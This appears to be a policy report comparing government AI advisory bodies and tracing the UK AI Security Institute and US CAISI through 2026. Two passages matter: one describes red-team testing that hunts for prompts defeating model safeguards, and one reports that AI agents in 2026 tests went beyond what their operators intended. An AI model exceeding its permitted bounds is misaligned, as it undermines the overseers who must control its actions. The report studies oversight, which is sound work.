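No single design feature separates the first-wave bodies that lasted from the ones that ended. Most of those with a clear effect on law had an end date and worked closely with the people drafting the rules. The Danish and French councils, both still active, work at some distance from ministers and share staff with an older ethics body. There are too few cases to show that either arrangement caused the result, but they do show that a statute was not enough. A law created New York's task force but gave it no access to the city's systems.

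### Thirteen bodies compared

The table covers thirteen advisory bodies. They include the UK's AI Council and Denmark's 2018 expert group, but not the UK's Office for AI, which made policy itself. A body counts as close to a minister if the executive ran it day to day.

Influence is "clear" if a specific recommendation later appeared in a law or official rule and documents or a close match connect the two. It is "some" if the body probably contributed but others wanted the same thing or the government had already decided on it. It is "little" if outsiders can trace few official changes to the body's advice. These ratings are judgements. A reader who gives more weight to the European Commission's citation of the German commission might rate that body "clear", and one who requires a citation might lower the Danish expert group's rating.

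| Body | Statute | Own budget and staff | Power to obtain information | Duty to respond | Close to a minister | Fixed term | Instrument others use | Survival | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Promised only | Partly | No | Promised only | Yes | No | Yes | Absorbed 2025 | Clear |
| UK AI Council | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Ended 2023 | Some |
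| EU High-Level Expert Group | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expired 2020 | Clear |
| German Data Ethics Commission | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Expired 2019 | Some |
| Danish expert group | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Expired 2018 | Clear |
| Danish Data Ethics Council | No | Shared | No | No | No | No | No | Active | Little |
| French pilot committee | No | Shared | No | No | No | Yes | No | Made permanent 2024 | Little |
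| Swedish committee (Komet) | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Expired 2022 | Little |
| Austrian robot council | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Lapsed | Little |
| Singapore advisory council | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Some |
| Canadian advisory council | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Active | Little |
| New York task force | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Expired 2019 | Some |
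| US National Security Commission on AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Expired 2021 | Clear |

Governments hardly ever gave these advisers the power to obtain information or committed themselves to responding to them, so the effects of both features are largely unknown.

### Counting the endings

By December 2026, nine of the thirteen bodies had ended, three were active, and the status of Singapore's was unclear. Four of the nine that ended had clear influence, but none of the three active ones did. At first sight, permanence seems to reduce an advisory body's influence.

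The picture changes when the endings are split by type:

| Fate | Bodies | Clear influence | Some influence | Little influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired on schedule | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ended without a set date | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four influential bodies that ended were temporary and closed as planned after finishing their work. That leaves three endings to explain, two in Britain and one in Austria.

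No government ended any of the thirteen bodies before a date it had set, so even "closed early" is too strong for these three. The British centre's work went to other teams, while the AI Council and the Austrian council ended when ministers stopped appointing members. Such endings are easy to miss. When the British centre's outside board closed in 2023, the government updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers, according to a report cited by Computer Weekly.

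Reclassifying one case changes the result. Austria's minister had appointed the robot council for a limited period, so its end could count as a scheduled expiry. Three of the seven bodies that expired on schedule would then have had clear influence, compared with one of the other two, and the apparent advantage of temporary bodies would disappear.

### Statute

Neither of the two bodies created by law still exists, while three of the ten others with a known fate do. Both laws were American and set an end date, so this difference is not evidence against creating bodies by statute. Excluding the six bodies that expired on schedule leaves no statutory body to compare. The first wave therefore cannot show whether a law protects a standing adviser, and the best evidence is still Lewis's finding that statutory agencies in the United States faced about half the yearly risk of closure that non-statutory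 ones did.

A statutory basis does not explain influence either. The EU group and the Danish expert group shaped laws without a statutory basis. Both American bodies had one, but only the National Security Commission on AI also had money, staff and willing partners in Congress.

British ministers were willing to give some advisory bodies a statutory basis, as the Institute for Government's *Government and academia* shows. The Trade Act 2021 replaced a non-statutory commission on trade and agriculture with a statutory one, and a 2022 act set up the Animal Sentience Committee. Between the two acts, ministers dropped the plan to legislate for the data ethics centre. One likely reason for the difference is that the trade commission's narrow task, scrutinising new trade agreements, was easy to write into a bill. The Committee on Standards in Public Life still found the centre's purpose unclear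 in 2020.

The EU has since given its AI advisers a legal basis. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel and a forum of companies, campaigners and academics, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. The European Commission announced the forum's 174 members on 1 June 2026. The EU would have to amend the Act to abolish either body, but it is too early to judge their influence.

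### Resources, information and replies

The American comparison is the best evidence for giving a body its own budget and staff. The security commission could turn its recommendations into draft clauses, while New York's volunteers relied on city employees and spent months without basic facts. But the EU group had no budget or staff of its own, yet it influenced the AI Act more than any other body did. Resources matter more when advisers have to investigate something, whereas the EU group could write principles from its members' own knowledge, with European Commission officials coordinating the work.

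Sharing staff may help a body survive. Denmark's council and France's committee both rely on staff from organisations that would exist anyway, so a minister saves little by closing either body. Canada's council has survived without sharing staff.

New York is also the clearest case for giving these bodies the power to obtain information. The security commission received classified briefings, but the agencies it advised stood to gain from its proposals. Being part of government can sometimes substitute for legal power. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that it probably helped the later institutes negotiate access to leading AI models, because companies feared stricter enforcement if they refused.

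Britain's six-month deadline for replies is the only example of a duty to respond, and ministers missed it twice. It was a policy promise, so its failure does not show that a legal duty would fail. In their joint response on the plans for the centre, the British Academy and Royal Society suggested that other regulators might need to be required to consult the centre and take account of its recommendations. This would have put pressure on organisations with legal powers of their own, but the government did not adopt it.

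The EU group managed without a duty on its sponsor to respond because the European Commission wanted its advice. Such a duty matters most when a sponsor would rather not respond.

### Closeness to a minister

Bodies closer to the executive tended to have more influence but were less likely to survive. Three of the eight bodies run by the executive had clear influence and three had some. Of the three more distant bodies, only the American security commission had clear influence, and it had its own route into legislation through Congress.

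The pattern for survival is nearly the reverse. Of the five bodies that were close to the executive and had no firm end date themselves, three have ended, Canada's is active, and the status of Singapore's is unclear. The Danish and French councils, which are further from the executive, are still active.

The British centre shows how quickly a minister's interest can fade. Julia Lopez, then minister for media, data and digital infrastructure, was a guest at the new board's first meeting in October 2021, according to minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The board closed less than two years later. In answers that techUK (2023) published the month after, the centre described itself as part of its department and said it worked "extremely closely" with policy teams. Working this closely helped its staff get the transparency standard into government, but left ministers free to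 give the staff other work.

The Institute for Government sees benefits in close and flexible advice. The centre's original sponsor, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, created a pool of outside experts in 2021 and later used it to replace its scientific advisory council. The pool had 58 members by 2025, and the Institute credits it with supporting the evidence behind legislation. But members of such a pool, like the experts who replaced the centre's board, advise only when officials ask.

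### End dates and instruments

Three of the seven bodies with a fixed term had clear influence, compared with one of the six others. A deadline can help if the advice arrives shortly before a decision, as advice from the American commission and Denmark's expert group did.

The content of the Danish proposals also mattered. *Data for the Benefit of the People* (2018), by the Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics, contained nine recommendations, including a data ethics oath, a toolbox, a national effort to spread knowledge and company declarations on data ethics. The declarations became law because parliament could add them to existing rules on annual reports, while an oath or a knowledge campaign is much harder to turn into a legal duty.

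Sweden's Komet is a case against fixed terms. It had an end date and published a great deal, but outsiders can trace few decisions to it. The ethics board for England's Covid-19 contact-tracing app shows a greater danger. *Providing ethics advice in a pandemic, in theory and in practice* concludes that the board's short life and informal status made its difficulties worse. After the board ended, the government increasingly took ethics advice in private or avoided ethical scrutiny. A temporary body suits a question that one report can settle, but the pandemic kept raising new questions.

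Instruments have the most consistent record. All three bodies with a clear "yes" in the instruments column had clear or some influence. Their instruments have also outlasted their advisory role. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* used Britain's transparency records, along with German and Swiss registers, to study how governments use chatbots.

Part of this result is circular, however, because an instrument counts only if others use it, and that use is itself a kind of influence. Producing an instrument also did not ensure its authors' survival. The instrument itself survived when an organisation with staff took charge of it, as happened in Britain and Singapore.

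### Other explanations

Political turnover could explain some of these endings regardless of design, but the bodies that survived went through it too. The Austrian council and the British centre both worked under a rapid succession of ministers. France had six prime ministers between the July 2019 letter that launched the pilot and the September 2025 appointments to its successor. This may have contributed to the long delay, but no government closed the committee. Denmark's council survived a change of governing coalition in December 2022.

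A body that closes soon after a change of government has not necessarily closed because of it. Komet closed two months after a new Swedish government took office in October 2022, but the previous government had set the date a year earlier. The American security commission delivered its final report about six weeks after the presidency changed parties. A change of government seems most dangerous for bodies that need a minister to renew their membership or purpose.

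The shift of attention to advanced AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains even less. Five of the nine endings came earlier, Komet's end date was already fixed, and it is uncertain when Austria's council stopped. The explanation therefore applies mainly to Britain, where Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board* noted that the government disbanded the eight-member board shortly before the AI safety summit of November 2023. The board's minutes support a connection, since they show safety work competing for the centre's staff. But ministers had abandoned the statute 14 months before ChatGPT appeared.

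The same shift helped the French committee. The digital minister asked it for an opinion on generative AI, and the government made the committee permanent less than a year after receiving the opinion.

Whether a law was about to be drafted better explains which bodies had influence. The EU group advised before the AI Act, and the American commission had a defence bill every year. The German commission also had a coming law in mind. It held that ethical principles could not replace regulation, according to DataEthics.eu's *German Data Ethics Commission*, and it published its opinion 18 months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. No comparable bill was pending when New York's task force reported, and the city council took six years to legislate for a similar central body.

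A government that plans to legislate has reason both to appoint a temporary group and to use its advice. The coming law may therefore explain both the end date and the influence, which weakens the case for fixed terms. But pending legislation does not guarantee that a government will follow the advice. France's pilot committee advised on generative AI while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and the French government went against that advice in the talks.

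Whether a legislature acts can depend on conditions that advisers don't control. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined 181 state bills on AI from 2018 to 2022, of which only 27 became law. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. There was weaker evidence that they were more likely to do so when Democrats controlled the whole state government. Good advice given during a recession might therefore not lead to legislation.

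### What published comparisons found

Researchers have compared ethics bodies in several ways, but none of the main studies follows AI advisers from their creation to their end.

Köhler, Reis and Saxena (2020), in *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees*, contacted 146 committees around the world in early 2018 and received answers from 87. Almost a quarter of these had made no ethics recommendations to their governments in 2017, and only 12 of the 77 that answered a question on staffing had enough staff. In their opinion, based partly on European models, committees founded through a legal process were more likely to last because such a process implies some public support. The survey could not test this because it did not include committees that had closed.

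Koporc (2026) and two colleagues surveyed the EU's national ethics councils in 2024, using a 114-question survey, and analysed answers from 26 bodies in 23 countries. France's digital pilot took part, but most of the others worked mainly on bioethics or research ethics. Twenty bodies reported formal safeguards for their independence, and 21 said that nobody else could revise their opinions. Resources were scarcer, as five bodies had no money and the average staff was equivalent to four full-time posts.

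Of the 43 individual members and staff who gave their views in the survey, 35 agreed that decision-makers took their council's opinions into account when relevant, but only 13 thought its funding was adequate. The first figure is encouraging, but the respondents were not neutral judges of their own influence. The survey also cannot show whether a legal mandate helps, because 25 of the 26 bodies had one under Koporc and colleagues' definition, which covers bodies set up by either a law or an official decision.

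*Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems* (Pykett, Antanavičiūte and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted in 2024 with 60 advisers and civil servants in Britain, Germany and Australia. It suggests that some committees give up influence in exchange for formal independence. Köhler and colleagues, by contrast, had listed independence among the conditions for advice to matter.

The evidence for a trade-off between independence and influence is weak. Pykett and colleagues, who propose it, quote one adviser who felt appointed to "rubber-stamp" decisions and another who warned of officials shopping around for a suitable committee. These accounts show how an official can misuse a compliant adviser, but not that an independent one would achieve less. A German civil servant gave them more relevant evidence, saying that officials evaluate the statutory German Ethics Council's advice but don't have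 to follow it. The thirteen AI bodies fit the idea only loosely, since the American security commission was independent of the executive and still had clear influence.

The closest comparison of AI bodies comes from American states. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran up to 64 web searches for each of the 50 states and found AI committees in 31 states but published reports in only 18. Some of the other 13 committees may still have been working, but outsiders have little basis for judging a body that has published nothing. The reports gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they often discussed only briefly.

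Migineishvili and colleagues also wrote that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, citing Parinandi and colleagues. But the models of adoption in that study don't include a measure of AI advisory committees. Its analysis of individual votes does consider whether a legislator sat on the committee responsible for a bill, but that is not an advisory committee. The effect of the state advisory committees on legislation is therefore still an open question.

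### How far the evidence goes

Thirteen cases are very few for testing seven features. Even if each feature were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. Several features also occur together. For example, the Danish and French councils are both distant from ministers and both rely on an older ethics body, so the comparison cannot show which of these features helped them survive.

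The selection is also uneven, because well-known bodies leave more documents and attract more research. Pykett and colleagues identified hundreds of ethics committees and boards in three countries, and Pykett (2025), in *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems (Part 2)*, warned that such bodies can appear and disappear surprisingly quickly. The Berkman Klein Center's *German Digital Council* (2021), a study of another German advisory body, noted that several foreign governments had taken an interest in the council. An obscure committee that closed after two meetings is unlikely to receive the same attention.

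Influence is the hardest outcome to measure. The University of Birmingham's *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems (Part 1)* found little existing evidence on who gives governments ethics advice or what effect it has. Influence is easier to trace in written records when a body proposes specific clauses, because readers can recognise the clauses later. A member who privately persuades a minister to drop a harmful project may leave no evidence.

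The active councils' recent recommendations have also had less time to produce results. The German commission issued its opinion seven years ago, while the French committees made their recommendations on brain data only in April 2026. If the next bioethics law adopts those recommendations, France's rating will have to change.

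## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute examines the most advanced AI models, often before companies release them. Since it began as a taskforce in April 2023, it has had four names and worked under two departments and three prime ministers. It has far more money and technical expertise than the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had, and companies have fixed flaws that its staff found. But it has no statutory basis and cannot require companies to give it access to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model without submitting it for testing. The government still has not introduced the AI law that Labour promised in 2024.

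### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Ministers based the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

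At first the taskforce was also supposed to build British capability in the technology and promote its use in public services. By September 2023 it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was focused on the risks of the most advanced models. Hogarth published his first progress report two days after the ethics centre's board met for the last time. He wrote that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had employed only one full-time researcher on such models when he arrived. The taskforce had its own advisory board, which included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

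Sunak relaunched the taskforce as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said its purposes were to understand what advanced systems can do, work with developers to make models safer before release, and give the government independent evidence. The ethics centre had also advised government but had never examined companies' unreleased products.

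### Money, staff and computers

| | Ethics centre | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| First funding | £9 million for three years | £100 million initially, for the taskforce |
| Staff | About 33 full-time equivalents in March 2024 | More than 100 technical experts in October 2026 |
| Main methods | Policy reviews, public research and pilots | Tests of AI models and scientific research |
| Access to companies' systems | Voluntary | Voluntary, often before release |
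| Statute | Promised in 2018, dropped in 2021 | Planned from 2024, no bill by December 2026 |

The institute's staff figure comes from *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech the minister gave in October. To recruit such people, the institute offered more than normal civil service pay, advertising research posts in 2024 and 2025 at up to about £145,000 a year, including an allowance for technical skills. AI companies can pay several times as much, so the institute also relies on people who want to do this work in government.

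The institute's researchers need powerful computers to run a model thousands of times, or to study a model that anyone can download. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, referred to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that ministers had announced two months earlier. The ethics centre had little use for such computers because it mostly studied how organisations used AI.

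The institute's current cost is harder to determine. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not give the institute's share.

### Access by agreement

In a typical test before release, a company gives the institute's staff access to a nearly finished model, sometimes with some of its safeguards turned off. The staff might ask the model for help making a biological weapon, or have it try to break into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. They also look for prompts that defeat the safeguards. They send their findings to the company, which decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it anyway.

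Leading developers agreed to this kind of testing at the Bletchley summit, but months later, in 2024, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The House of Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developer that refused, according to its statement on Wired-Gov. Naming would have put pressure on companies without a new law, but only on those that cared about their reputation in Britain.

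Cooperation later improved, and by 2026 a refusal from Anthropic was unusual enough to make the news. In September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had bypassed the institute for the first time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported the refusal. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models.

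The dispute seems to have been short. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The mention of the US government suggests that British access to American models may depend on it as well as on the companies.

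On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told the Conservative MP David Reed that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). This is generally true, but Elmore did not mention that one of those models had reached the market three months earlier without such a test.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, examined the arrangement in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*. It praised the institute's expertise but warned that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also leaves open what happens when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The committee's list of ten gaps in the British system included the lack of legal powers to obtain models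 and to halt their release.

Narayan began his October speech with the factory inspectors Parliament created in 1833, as an example of a state building the expertise to protect people from a new technology. Those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, but the institute's scientists have no such right to enter an AI laboratory.

### What the tests changed

The clearest evidence that the institute has influenced products comes from the developers. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a way around the safeguards on its Claude models, and that it had restructured the safeguards instead of just closing that gap. OpenAI said the same month that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Companies choose which findings to publish, but they have little reason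 to invent flaws in their own products.

A more recent company statement is less informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to MPs, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company greatly valued its work with the institute on the safety and security of its models. She gave no example of a model that Anthropic had changed or delayed as a result. Evidence that a company had postponed a release because of the institute's findings would be much stronger.

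In 2024 the institute also released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models, which outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR have adopted. Like Singapore's AI Verify, it saves testers from starting from scratch. It would probably remain useful if the institute closed, although someone else would have to maintain it.

Ministers use the institute's measurements to explain how quickly AI is changing. Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that, according to the institute's tests, the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute has also found that recent open models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This matters for policy because a developer cannot recall a model once people have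 copied it.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He drew on conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, and asked the institute to publish a letter, signed by its directors, that had briefed him on the risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute probably influenced what Burnham said, but so did other events. According to *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026), a cyberattack that probably used AI tools had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions.

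#### The National Cyber Security Centre

The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computer systems. Since October the two have been working out how the state should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

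The institute is also supplying evidence for possible changes to the national framework for assessing cyber security and to a planned statutory code of practice. The government is considering how the rules around its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover serious AI incidents and near misses. The institute's work could therefore become part of the law through cyber security legislation, even if ministers never introduce a separate AI bill.

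The institute itself needed the cyber centre's help in 2026. That summer the institute, like OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended during testing. The institute's staff had deliberately allowed its agents internet access. Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at AI companies.

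That finding was embarrassing for a body that advises others on controlling AI. The institute stopped the relevant work and investigated. It deserves credit for publishing the results, but no outside regulator could have required it to. It is now limiting internet access and monitoring tests as they run, partly on the cyber centre's advice.

### "Safety" becomes "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025. A ministerial statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), said the institute would deal with serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The statement said its work "does not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias". The institute's partners would include the defence ministry's science laboratory.

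The government may have narrowed the remit. The statement said the listed risks had always been the team's priorities, but in 2023 the government had planned for the team to examine biased outputs and systemic discrimination too. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the team's scope.

The statement said that other teams were handling bias, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance. Both had come from the ethics centre. Bias therefore left the institute's remit only a month after the department had broken up the centre's successor unit, which had specialised in the subject.

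The other reading is that a narrower focus on security protected the institute. Security work is easier to defend in a spending round than work on the broad effects of AI, and it gives the institute allies in the intelligence agencies, the police and the armed forces. The new name also suited relations with Washington, where the Trump administration was hostile to much of the earlier talk about AI safety. Those relations mattered because the institute depends on access to American models.

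The institute did well after the change, which fits this second reading but does not prove it. Models also became more dangerous and incidents more frequent, so ministers might have funded the work under either name. Its research stayed broader than "security" suggests. It has since published a large study of how chatbots persuade people, and it still works with developers on making models behave as intended. The change hurt its study of discrimination by systems already in use the most, and its research on advanced models the least.

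### The missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. According to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, DSIT intended a bill to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties and make the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body.

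Parliament has not received such a bill. In April 2026 Narayan, then a junior minister, answered a question about compulsory safety assessments by saying that rules for nearly all AI should apply to how people use it (Parallel Parliament). He said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform the government's decisions.

That summer's incidents cast doubt on this position. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also questioned whether Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, should chair a public research agency while taking a senior lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford had sat on the taskforce's advisory board. People with his experience are scarce, and the state often has to compete for them with the companies it is trying to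 assess.

Narayan said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this was an overstatement, since a developer who copies material without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Restricting development in Britain also does little for people there who use models trained elsewhere. In his speech of 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit to an AI bill.

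By December the government had decided to seek international agreement first. It hoped to agree common safeguards during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. Burnham had already asked the institute to publish proposals for technical standards. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could* (2026).

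Reynolds's concern is reasonable. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a company that dislikes British rules could release its products elsewhere first. The EU imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and they still sell there, but its market is much larger than Britain's. An international agreement would also make countries less tempted to weaken their rules to attract companies.

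But this argument against compelling companies to hand over models doesn't apply to a short act that would establish the institute, define its functions and protect its right to publish, because such an act would place no duty on any developer. Ministers have let both proposals wait, although the short act would be much easier to pass.

Ministers also postponed legislation for the ethics centre while they worked out which powers it needed, and later dropped the legislation. Labour has not formally abandoned its plan, but the plan depends on an international agreement and could be delayed for years, because Britain cannot decide when other governments will agree.

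### The end of the department

On 22 July 2026 Burnham, the new prime minister, announced that he was breaking up DSIT. In its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the government justified this by arguing that technology and innovation were the foundation of industry, culture and public services rather than separate sectors. Michelle Donelan had used a similar argument when she dropped the Office for AI's separate name two years earlier.

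Science and innovation policy went to an enlarged business department. The Government Digital Service moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, taking the algorithmic transparency work back to the department that had founded the ethics centre. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work and supports the prime minister. The old department's official page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, now describes it as having "existed until 2026".

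Reactions to the break-up were mostly critical. A former adviser to the department called its abolition "an act of national self-harm" in Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* Donna Phillips of the Royal Statistical Society welcomed Narayan's promotion but feared the change would disrupt work on AI regulation. Dunlop pointed out that Narayan's responsibilities were now split between two departments, neither of which ran the Government Digital Service.

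There is a good case, though, that the move brought the institute closer to power. Narayan attends cabinet, and Burnham is to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. When the institute moved, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Few government scientists have had such direct access to a prime minister. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which gives the institute a role in his foreign policy.

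The same closeness leaves it exposed to each prime minister's interests. Burnham had said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI, according to Khan, and a successor might not be persuaded. Personal links can also end quickly. Leung stepped back from both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed as vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, but her successor as the prime minister's adviser had not yet been chosen.

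The Cabinet Office also leads AI adoption across the civil service, and the new taskforce is meant to find growth opportunities. The ethics centre's staff had worked under similar pressures. A warning about a model could be awkward for colleagues who want departments to use it. If the prime minister were willing to listen, being close to the prime minister would help the institute press such a warning.

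So far, the institute has handled political change better than the ethics centre did. It survived the defeat of the Conservative government that created it, a change of Labour prime minister and the abolition of its department. Its technical skills have become more valuable with each new generation of models, so each government has had a reason to keep it.

Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one in July. The delay overlapped with the institute's move between departments. The institute then proposed a date during a recess, when the MPs would be away.

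## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The US AI Safety Institute has had three names since the Biden administration founded it in 2023. It is still formally part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and it still tests advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. But in 2026 it lost two directors, the Trump administration told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, and the White House began to take over its management. A House committee unanimously backed a bill that would establish the institute by law, but the bill had not passed by December.

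### From safety to standards

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and placed it within NIST, which develops measurements and technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, which suited an institute that needed their cooperation. No act of Congress established the institute or defined its tasks, so the president and the commerce secretary decided whether it existed and what it did.

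One of the US AI Safety Institute's first products was draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Software companies commented on the draft in SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter to the institute's first head, Elizabeth Kelly. That year the institute also signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, examined models before release with its British counterpart, and hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco.

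In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security for too long. The centre was to be the industry's main point of contact in the government. It would test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and compare American systems with those of adversaries.

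Lutnick also asked the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is an odd task for a testing body, because its findings could give a foreign regulator reasons to act against an American company.

The work otherwise changed less than Lutnick's language did. The centre stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. Its new emphasis was on risks that defence and intelligence officials recognise, as the British institute's had been when it was renamed four months earlier.

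The centre's best-known publications after the change were about Chinese models. It reported on several of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. NIST's list of the centre's news shows far fewer published assessments, so the centre seems to have kept most of its results private even before anyone ordered it to.

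### Two directors and five agreements

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The White House removed him after four days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Chris Fall succeeded Burns but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

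Around the time Burns was removed, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when a senior Commerce Department official described it to the news website The Information.

In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, some before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI policy. Five leading American developers were now taking part, up from two under Biden.

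Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. The agreements seem to have continued.

### The halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, work close to the centre's own. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

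A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and a company may need time to repair a weakness that testers have found. But the centre could have withheld particular details or delayed a report, as security researchers often do.

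One of the first objections came from the president's own party. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that publishing results helps other researchers, and that businesses had used the centre's reports on DeepSeek to avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also wanted the centre and the NSA to work together, which implies that he saw the classified process as a useful addition to open research but a poor replacement for it.

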